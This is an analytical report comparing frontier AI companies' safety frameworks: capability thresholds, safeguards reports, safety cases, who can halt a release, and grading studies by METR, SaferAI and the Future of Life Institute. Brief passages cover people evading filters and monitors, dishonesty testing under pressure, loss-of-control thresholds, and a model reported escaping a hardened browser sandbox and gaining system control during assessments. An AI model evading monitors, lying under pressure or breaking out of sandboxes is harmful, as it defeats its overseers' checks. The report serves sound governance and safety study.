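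For each safeguard, the company should also choose a measure of its effectiveness and a minimum result. Possible measures include the resources testers need to defeat a filter, the time OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered weakness, and how easily testers can open new accounts without detection. These are illustrations, and the framework gives no minimum values. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, objects that without a stated level of assurance the document is not much of a commitment. The objection seems right about adherence, because outsiders can't check whether a safeguard met an unpublished standard. OpenAI could reply that numbers fixed in April 2025 might fit later attacks badly.

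### Remaining risk and safety cases

OpenAI's staff then compile a Safeguards Report. It should match each route to harm with the safeguards against it, give evidence of how well they work, assess the remaining risk and note any limitations. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group also considers how capable the model is and how much risk other companies' models already pose.

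The Safeguards Report serves much the same purpose as a safety case. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. In their account, a framework sets policy for the whole company, while a safety case applies that policy to one system. The writer of the safety case sends it to a team that looks for faults, and a decision-maker sees it only after that team approves.

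Google DeepMind's framework explicitly uses the term "safety case". Once a model reaches one of the framework's misuse thresholds, the company may deploy it externally only after the appropriate internal body finds the safety case adequate. Reaching a threshold therefore triggers a requirement to show that external deployment is safe.

For OpenAI's High threshold, the main claim might be that releasing the model would not significantly increase the chance of a novice creating a known biological threat. Suppose, for illustration, that filters and refusals stop 95% of a malicious user's attempts and that monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 200 gets through (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). But a persistent user who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

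The argument therefore also needs evidence that the company would ban such a user early and that the user couldn't easily return under another name. It needs evidence for the assumption that the safeguards fail independently too, since people who are good at getting past filters are probably also good at avoiding monitors. Both gaps are easier to find when the company has to write out the argument than when it only lists its safeguards, which is perhaps the best reason to require a safety case.

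Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case, because nobody knows how to make a robust argument that a frontier system is safe. The open problems they list include how to specify the main claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far evaluation results generalise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is slightly more optimistic about the near term. It argues that companies can already produce rudimentary safety cases from their existing frameworks, but that safety cases for future systems will probably require significant research breakthroughs.

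### Who decides

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. It can't block a release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair, appoints its members to one-year terms, and may make decisions without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

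This arrangement is useful because it makes clear who is responsible. But only executives who also answer for the company's commercial results, and a board that may hear about the decision afterwards, have formal power to stop a release. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Outside evaluators have no vote, but they may contribute evidence when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable evaluators are available.

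Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical in the biological category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard. The halt applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, but OpenAI can end it by writing a standard and judging that it has met it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's first Critical finding concerned cybersecurity, and it judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

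One clause can lower OpenAI's requirements at either level. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI therefore cannot simply match a careless rival, though if the rival had almost no safeguards, being more protective would not require much. Fortune (2025) described the clause somewhat more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

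### How researchers identified the common elements

The most detailed evidence that other companies have similar plans comes from METR, which sorts the contents of the published documents under common headings and quotes the relevant passages from each company. The first version of this comparison, from August 2024, covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 version covers twelve companies and nine elements. These elements divide the update's list more finely and add accountability and a plan for revising the document.

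| Element in METR's December 2025 comparison | Frameworks that include it, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
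| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

By this count, the four elements in the update are common but far from universal. Six frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements: those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains four. Full capability elicitation is the least common element, and the rest of an if-then commitment depends on it. Eleven frameworks include conditions for halting deployment or development, but only six include conditions for halting both.

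METR began by looking for what the first three frameworks shared, so those three unsurprisingly still have every element. A list that started from Cohere's framework, which focuses more on malware, discrimination and insecure code, might have looked rather different.

The table also records only whether an element is present, and a heading can cover very unequal commitments. Under conditions for halting development, METR includes Microsoft's promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, and OpenAI's instruction to halt at Critical. It also includes NVIDIA because of one sentence, which mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but does not specify when that would be. For Google DeepMind, METR quotes examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable enough to continue, so readers have to infer that it would otherwise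 stop. Each of the four companies counts equally toward the total. METR prints the passages beside its headings and warns that some of the policies differ substantially, but the totals alone don't show these differences.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises what companies, governments and researchers think about how to write an effective framework. It groups the emerging practices into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The paper came out on 5 February 2025, just before the Paris deadline, when several companies had yet to publish, so it is better evidence of what informed people thought a framework should contain than of how many frameworks contained it. Buhl et al. offer it as a starting point for discussion because the frameworks were new and changing quickly.

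The update's list of four elements omits their third area, governance. The OpenAI example suggests that this omission matters, because the framework's effectiveness depends largely on who can accept the remaining risk and who can overrule them.

The two studies and the update broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. Bucknall also belonged to the update's writing group, and the AI Security Institute, which presents the *Emerging Practices* paper as its own work, helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. This overlap matters more for the choice of headings than for claims that a passage appears in a document, which anyone can check.

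Neither study can show whether companies follow their frameworks. If OpenAI had skipped every biological test it promised in 2025, METR's table would look the same. A gap in the table is also weak evidence about conduct. For example, xAI's framework has no entry under full elicitation, but its staff may still do that work. A gap does show that METR found no published promise of this kind in the framework, so the framework contains no such promise to hold the company to. The entries apply only to the versions that METR read.

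The common pattern is also weak evidence that the elements are the right ones. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to write about thresholds, mitigations and accountability, and they could read each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its five conditions for tracking a capability. Such borrowing is sensible and may well spread good practice, but it can spread mistakes just as easily. Agreement among the twelve companies therefore supports an approach less than it would if they had each arrived at it separately.

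## How far the frameworks differ in scope and precision

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons, but they differ widely in when a company must act and what it must then do. In the second edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues use a table to compare the risks each company covers, its risk levels and its safeguards. The version below condenses that table and adds details from the passages that METR quotes. It describes the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

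| Company and version | Covered risks | Type of threshold | Prescribed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (second framework added May 2026) | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Described capabilities, two levels | High: safeguards and security controls. Critical: halt development until a Critical standard exists |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced February 2026) | CBRN; AI research; cyber under assessment | Described capabilities, tied to safety levels | Stricter deployment and security standards |
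| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (replaced April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Described capabilities, with earlier alert thresholds | Set security levels; safety case before external deployment |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Cyber; chemical and biological | Threat scenarios the model would enable | High: do not release. Critical: stop development |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; AI research | Described capabilities | No public deployment without appropriate safeguards |
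| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | Described capabilities, four levels | High or Critical: further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; manipulation; discrimination at scale | Model-risk scores from 1 to 5 | Higher scores need more senior approval |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware; harm in ordinary use, such as discrimination | Likelihood and severity in context | Basic controls for all systems, extra ones by use |
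| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber; loss of control | Benchmark scores | Heightened safeguards for high-risk scenarios |
| Magic | Cyber; AI research; autonomous replication; biological | Benchmark scores, then described capabilities | Further tests and mitigations, or a halt to development |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse | Three risk levels | High risk: do not deploy |
| G42 | Biological; cyber; autonomy and manipulation | Four risk levels | Safeguards that increase with each level |

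### What changed in 2026

At least three rows are out of date. Anthropic has replaced its policy, and the other main changes are at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other nine companies may also have revised their documents since December 2025.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April and was still the latest version listed on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, in July. It adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below the main thresholds and cover significant but less severe risks. So far they exist for CBRN weapons and for AI research and misalignment. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but only the main thresholds require a safety case. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding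 protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

As in version 3.0, Google DeepMind may accept security below the stricter standard if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. When deciding on a release, it may also consider whether similarly capable models are already available with few mitigations, in which case its own release would add little risk.

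On 28 May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. The new framework has three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber and biological threats repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. The loss-of-control tiers are new and mostly exploratory. The framework has no tiers for manipulation because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing before release.

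OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. The new document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below the figures in the Preparedness Framework. The two documents describe capabilities in nearly identical terms, so the lower figures have no obvious effect on when a model reaches a cyber or biological tier.

### Risks that most frameworks leave out

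Fewer frameworks cover risks other than biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the December 2025 texts, six companies cover the automation of AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver name misalignment or loss of control. NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination, and only Cohere includes child sexual exploitation. The international report's table lists manipulation for Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and G42, although METR lists only biological and cyber threats for G42.

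The surveillance and sexual imagery that Bengio and colleagues single out as neglected would probably not meet OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability, because both mostly harm people one at a time and both were possible before frontier AI. Google DeepMind says that its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside its framework, so a company may still address a risk that its framework omits, but no threshold in the framework obliges it to.

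A company can also list a risk without setting a threshold for it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks' cyber sections and finds that Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA acknowledge the risk but set no threshold. xAI doesn't set one either. It relies on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, on the grounds that outside testers rated its models below human professionals at offensive hacking.

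Researchers can disagree even about whether a framework sets a threshold. Jackson and colleagues count Anthropic's version 2.2 among the frameworks with a cyber threshold, while Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, say that it has none. The framework describes a worrying cyber capability but adds that the exact threshold is not yet clear, which favours the second reading.

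### Descriptions, scores and judgements

The companies use the same labels for different things. OpenAI may release a High model once the safeguards are good enough, while at Meta, High means "do not release". OpenAI and Meta halt development of a model rated Critical, but Microsoft requires further review and mitigation. Google DeepMind and Amazon use the word "critical" for their main thresholds, which are closer in substance to OpenAI's High.

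OpenAI and Amazon both describe dangerous capabilities in words, and their biological thresholds both concern help for people who are not experts. But the same test results could put a model over OpenAI's threshold and under Amazon's. OpenAI compares the help with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares it with "other publicly available research or tools", a baseline that presumably moves as those tools improve. If a free model already gave novices the same help, Amazon could argue that its own model added nothing material, but OpenAI would still have to count the help. Amazon also requires that the user could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, while OpenAI requires only that the user could create a known threat.

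xAI uses numbers. Bengio and colleagues describe these as scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, but the passages that METR quotes don't quite fit that description. For biology and chemistry, xAI uses an internal benchmark and will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, it uses MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI accepts any dishonesty rate below one in two.

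The biology benchmark, used this way, measures whether the model refuses, so a model that knew the answer to every restricted question could still pass. This is partly reasonable because users get the model with its refusals in place, and the Seoul commitments allow thresholds that take safeguards into account. But the result is little help in judging the danger if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away. The limit on MASK is precise but lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

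NVIDIA's framework also uses numerical scores, mainly to determine who has to approve a model. Engineering teams document the results for models scoring 1 or 2. A score of 3 adds periodic review, and a score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by the head of a business unit. A score of 5 requires approval by an independent committee, and the framework gives NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee as an example. This makes it clear who is responsible for a decision, but an outsider can't tell what result would lead the committee to refuse.

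Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm, from low to very high, in the setting where people will use the model, and adapts its extra mitigations to that setting. This approach has no fixed threshold and suits harms that depend heavily on use. For instance, a biased model does more damage when screening job applicants than when summarising meetings. But the approach doesn't identify when a model has become dangerous in general, and an outsider would have to repeat the assessment for each use.

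Meta's framework calls for stopping development, the most direct response in the table, but only under strict conditions. The model must "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, and Meta must be unable to mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. In one scenario, AI carries out an entire break-in to a fully patched corporate network, either quickly or for much less than the black-market price.

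If a model seems to qualify, Meta pauses development and tries to bring the risk down to moderate. It also looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. If it finds none, development stays paused until adequate mitigations exist. Checking for other barriers is reasonable because completing one scenario may not be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it also lets Meta revise its scenarios after seeing how the model performed.

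### Two thresholds from the outside

Magic's first threshold is one of the easiest to check. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, the company promises to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned mitigations to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. To check this, an outsider would need the score or access to the model, and would need to know which problems Magic used, how many attempts the model had at each, and what tools it could use. Access is the main obstacle, because the promise takes effect before release. Once the model is public, anyone can run the test and check whether the policy has changed.

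However, a score of 51% shows only that the model is fairly good at programming. To decide whether it is dangerous, Magic relies on descriptions instead. One is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) by at least a factor of ten. Another is that a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Nobody can test the second directly, so to check Magic's judgment, an outsider would need to see how Magic thinks such an attack would unfold and its estimate for each step.

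OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is harder to check from the start. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for its Astra model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it.

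OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built an internal version from 20 newer flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. While taking that test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it escaped the protections of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

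This makes the finding plausible, but an outsider could not reconstruct it without knowing which other systems OpenAI tried, how often Astra failed, and how many successes count as "many". They would also need logs of what the experts did, because the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention. OpenAI's own summary is looser. It describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which would still allow a person to choose the target and correct its mistakes.

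The missing details matter more when a company reports that a model has stayed below a threshold than when it announces that a model has crossed one. A company has little reason to invent a finding that obliges it to add safeguards, although it may welcome the publicity. OpenAI, for example, had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. Anyone who doubted that rating would need the same kind of records for attacks that failed, including how hard the testers had tried.

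### When companies test and how much margin they leave

Naver aims to test for loss of control every three months, or sooner if a system's performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft checks for early signs of dangerous capability during and after initial training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and later versions only if new abilities could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

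Tests at fixed intervals can catch improvements that come from better prompts and tools, even when the model has not changed. Tests tied to new versions may miss these improvements, though Google DeepMind also monitors its models after release. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers some agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially extend what AI can do. Agents could cause damage inside a company long before customers see them.

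G42 presumes that one of its models is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. This is a sensible way for a company behind the frontier to save effort, but if the evaluation of the other company's model was wrong, G42's conclusion may be wrong too.

A company that tests less often needs a larger margin between its alert threshold and the dangerous level. If it tests every six months, the alert threshold has to be at least six months of progress below the dangerous level, or a model could pass both between tests. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds on this principle and may adjust them if progress speeds up. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. Sometimes that will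 be right, because a threshold can be too sensitive. But the framework does not state how large the margin should be, so outsiders can't tell whether a change fixes a badly set threshold or loosens the standard.

OpenAI adds safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and its second framework describes this practice as another kind of safety margin. The practice protects against inconclusive test results, but not against a test that wrongly indicates a model is below the threshold.

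### Pausing development and deleting weights

Bengio and colleagues also contrast frameworks that provide for deleting model weights with those that only pause development. Among the passages on halting that METR quotes, only the one from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentions deletion. If Anthropic could not secure a model to the required standard, even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights. If the problem was deployment, it would replace the model with a less capable one. The contrast in the report's table therefore seems to rest on this one policy version, which Anthropic has since replaced.

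A pause stops a model from becoming more capable but leaves the weights on the company's servers, where someone could still steal them. Deleting the weights removes that risk, unless someone has already copied them. It also destroys a very expensive asset, which gives a company a strong reason never to conclude that deletion is necessary. Amazon promises only to withhold deployment, which does not prevent the theft of a model that already exists.

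### A proposed common minimum

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum threshold that all companies could share while remaining free to set stricter ones. They compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in three areas. Their paper came out on 20 July 2026 but uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, so it omits the tracked levels added in April.

For cyberattacks, researchers first translated the companies' wording into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average damage, then subtracted the harm that would happen without AI and adjusted for how widely the company releases the model. They estimated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year if it were available to the public. To bring this below $1 billion, a company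 would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 68).

These dollar figures deserve little weight. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, and their starting estimate of global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Almost three-quarters of the extra harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. Defenders can also use AI against these, but the calculation leaves out that benefit. It is more useful for showing that the same AI model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on who has access.

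The floor would require a company to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This requirement does not depend on the dollar estimate. The first models to complete the attack were GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. The token limit matters because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens.

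Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt, but with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough to meet that requirement and trigger the floor. The chance of triggering it therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of triggering the floor in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues say that testers should fix the number in advance, but the floor is incomplete until somebody chooses it.

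A shared minimum standard would address differences like the one between OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks on cyber risk. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, as its framework required. Mythos Preview performed better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its framework did not tie them to that result.

Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical cyber level at the other two companies and concluded that a common version was not yet achievable. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. Comparing more companies might have helped a little, since Microsoft's Critical level, like OpenAI's, refers to novel strategies against hardened targets.

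The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons already resemble each other, but Anterola and colleagues could not derive a usable floor. They divided an attack into stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplied the chances of success at each. If a group would succeed at planning half the time without AI, even perfect help with planning can at most double its overall chance of success. Existing tests mostly measure planning and laboratory knowledge, and there are few good tests for the harder physical stages. There are also almost no past attacks to check the estimates against.

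Anthropic's trials show how uncertain the measurements are. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82, and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise.

For automated AI research, the proposed floor is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months. This comes from OpenAI's wording, with "several months" read as three. Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, measured over a year. Both amount to 12 months of extra progress: (5 − 1) × 3 for OpenAI and (2 − 1) × 12 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is vague enough to fit either.

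As a test, Anterola and colleagues used a combined index of benchmark scores. Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Opus 4.5 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4 points a year. That is 2.7 times the trend, which is below the floor, and about seven extra months of progress, which is short of twelve. But the equivalence between the companies holds only for those exact periods. Progress at twice the normal speed for years might well meet Anthropic's threshold but would never reach the proposed floor.

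### Whether the variety is useful

According to the second key update, such differences hinder coordination and common standards but may show over time which approaches work best. Anterola and colleagues stress the coordination problem. If companies can't compare thresholds, one of them can adopt a weaker trigger, release its models sooner and still claim commitments similar to its rivals'. The others then face pressure to follow. The frameworks partly support this worry, since both OpenAI and Google DeepMind may consider rivals' weaker safeguards when deciding how much protection a release needs.

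The argument for varied frameworks is that nobody yet knows the right test. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Leading models score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that once separated strong models from weak ones, and Astra has reached the maximum on ExploitBench. If every company had tied its threshold to one of these benchmarks, they would all have needed a replacement at the same time. Meta's scenarios and Cohere's attention to context may also catch dangers that a common benchmark would miss.

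Different approaches can teach people something only if the results are comparable. If two companies define a novice differently, use private tests and report only whether a model passed, outsiders can learn little from comparing them. A shared test would help even without a shared threshold. If every company published its models' results on the same simulated network attack, with the same budget and number of attempts, each could keep its own rule for what to do next, and outsiders could at least see which rules required action at a given level of ability.

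## Studies that grade the frameworks against set criteria

Frameworks are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests and terms, so some groups have graded them all against one list of criteria, and the marks are low. The most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), gave the best of twelve frameworks 34% and the worst 8%. A low mark mostly means that a company's written promises are few or vague. The company may still manage its risks better than its framework suggests.

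### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. SaferAI had already released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The full study followed in December. A revised version came out in 2026, but its marks are still for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

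The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises.

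One researcher initially graded three of the areas, and another graded governance. Two more then checked all 780 marks (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) for consistency. For every mark, the team published a reason, suggestions for improvement, and the passages it relied on, so readers who disagree can check the exact wording.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
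|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
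| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of each combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Companies did best on rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Some also described their security well. Amazon, for example, scored 74% for nearly three pages on how it protects model weights, including the encryption standards it uses.

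Companies scored lowest on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Nine scored zero and none scored above 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

The last row of the table gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice from any framework on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues give this total as 54% in their results but 51% in their summary. The difference comes from risk analysis, where the summary uses 28%, which is OpenAI's score. The summary therefore probably contains an error and 54% is the better figure.

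Either way, the imaginary company would score about three times the median, which suggests that companies could promise much more than they do. It's weaker evidence that they could do more in practice. Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the frontier developers, but 16 of the 65 best marks went to other companies. They point out that a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because it is under less pressure to carry them out.

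### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies about twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite in the second key update, no company received more than a C for its safety framework. One reviewer complained that companies rarely explained how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure.

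The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose current edition came out in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven reviewers, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, used evidence that the institute had collected up to 3 June, including public documents and survey answers from five of the companies. Not every reviewer graded every area. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones.

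The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for the frameworks area from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but the reviewers did the grading. The table compares the reviewers' framework grades with SaferAI's marks for the five companies that both have graded. The Winter 2025 grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

| Company | SaferAI total | Index, Summer 2025 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
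|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ | D |

The other four companies in the 2026 index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, have no published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. xAI, which has a published framework, received a D, only one step higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

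The reviewers criticized the published frameworks for rarely setting quantitative thresholds, which left it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also faulted the shortage of independent audits. Anthropic had committed to outside reviews of whether it follows its procedures, but the reviewers found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind and no oversight body at xAI.

They also criticised the lack of clear authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, Meta gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes.

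Companies had published several new documents by then. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 added loss of control to the risks it covers, which may have helped its grade. The institute's sheets on risk tolerance list the separate document in which Anthropic explains how it meets its legal duties, but not OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out six days before the deadline for evidence. OpenAI's C+ may therefore be based on only part of its written policy.

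News reports usually give the index's overall grades, which also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military work. Anthropic came first with a C+. These grades do not certify that any particular model is safe to use (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

### The standard from older industries

SaferAI's criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts established methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The institute's four indicators follow the same scheme, so both sets of grades are based on the same idea of good risk management.

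In this scheme, an organisation starts by stating its risk tolerance, a level of risk that it will not exceed. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Engineers then have to estimate whether a design meets the limit. In aviation and nuclear power, they use two kinds of diagram for this. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Once they have a probability for each branch, they can calculate the total risk.

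Campos and colleagues want AI companies to set paired thresholds for two kinds of measurement. One shows how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, and the other shows how well the safeguards work, such as how often people get past them. A more dangerous model would require better safeguards, so that the risk stays within the tolerance. If the company couldn't reach the required level of safeguards, it would stop development until it could.

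The governance criteria include a senior manager responsible for each risk, a chief risk officer who challenges decisions but does not make them, a board committee, and internal and external auditors. Banks and publicly traded companies already have many of these.

The low marks on risk tolerance are a little unfair, because companies in the industries used for comparison don't have to set their tolerance alone. In aviation, a public regulator sets the limit, not the manufacturer. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should ideally do this for AI too, and they ask companies to set their own limits only because nobody else has.

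### A stated harm without a stated probability

Campos and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on the hacking test Cybench, its developer must protect the weights at security level 3 (on a scale of how hard they are to steal) to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

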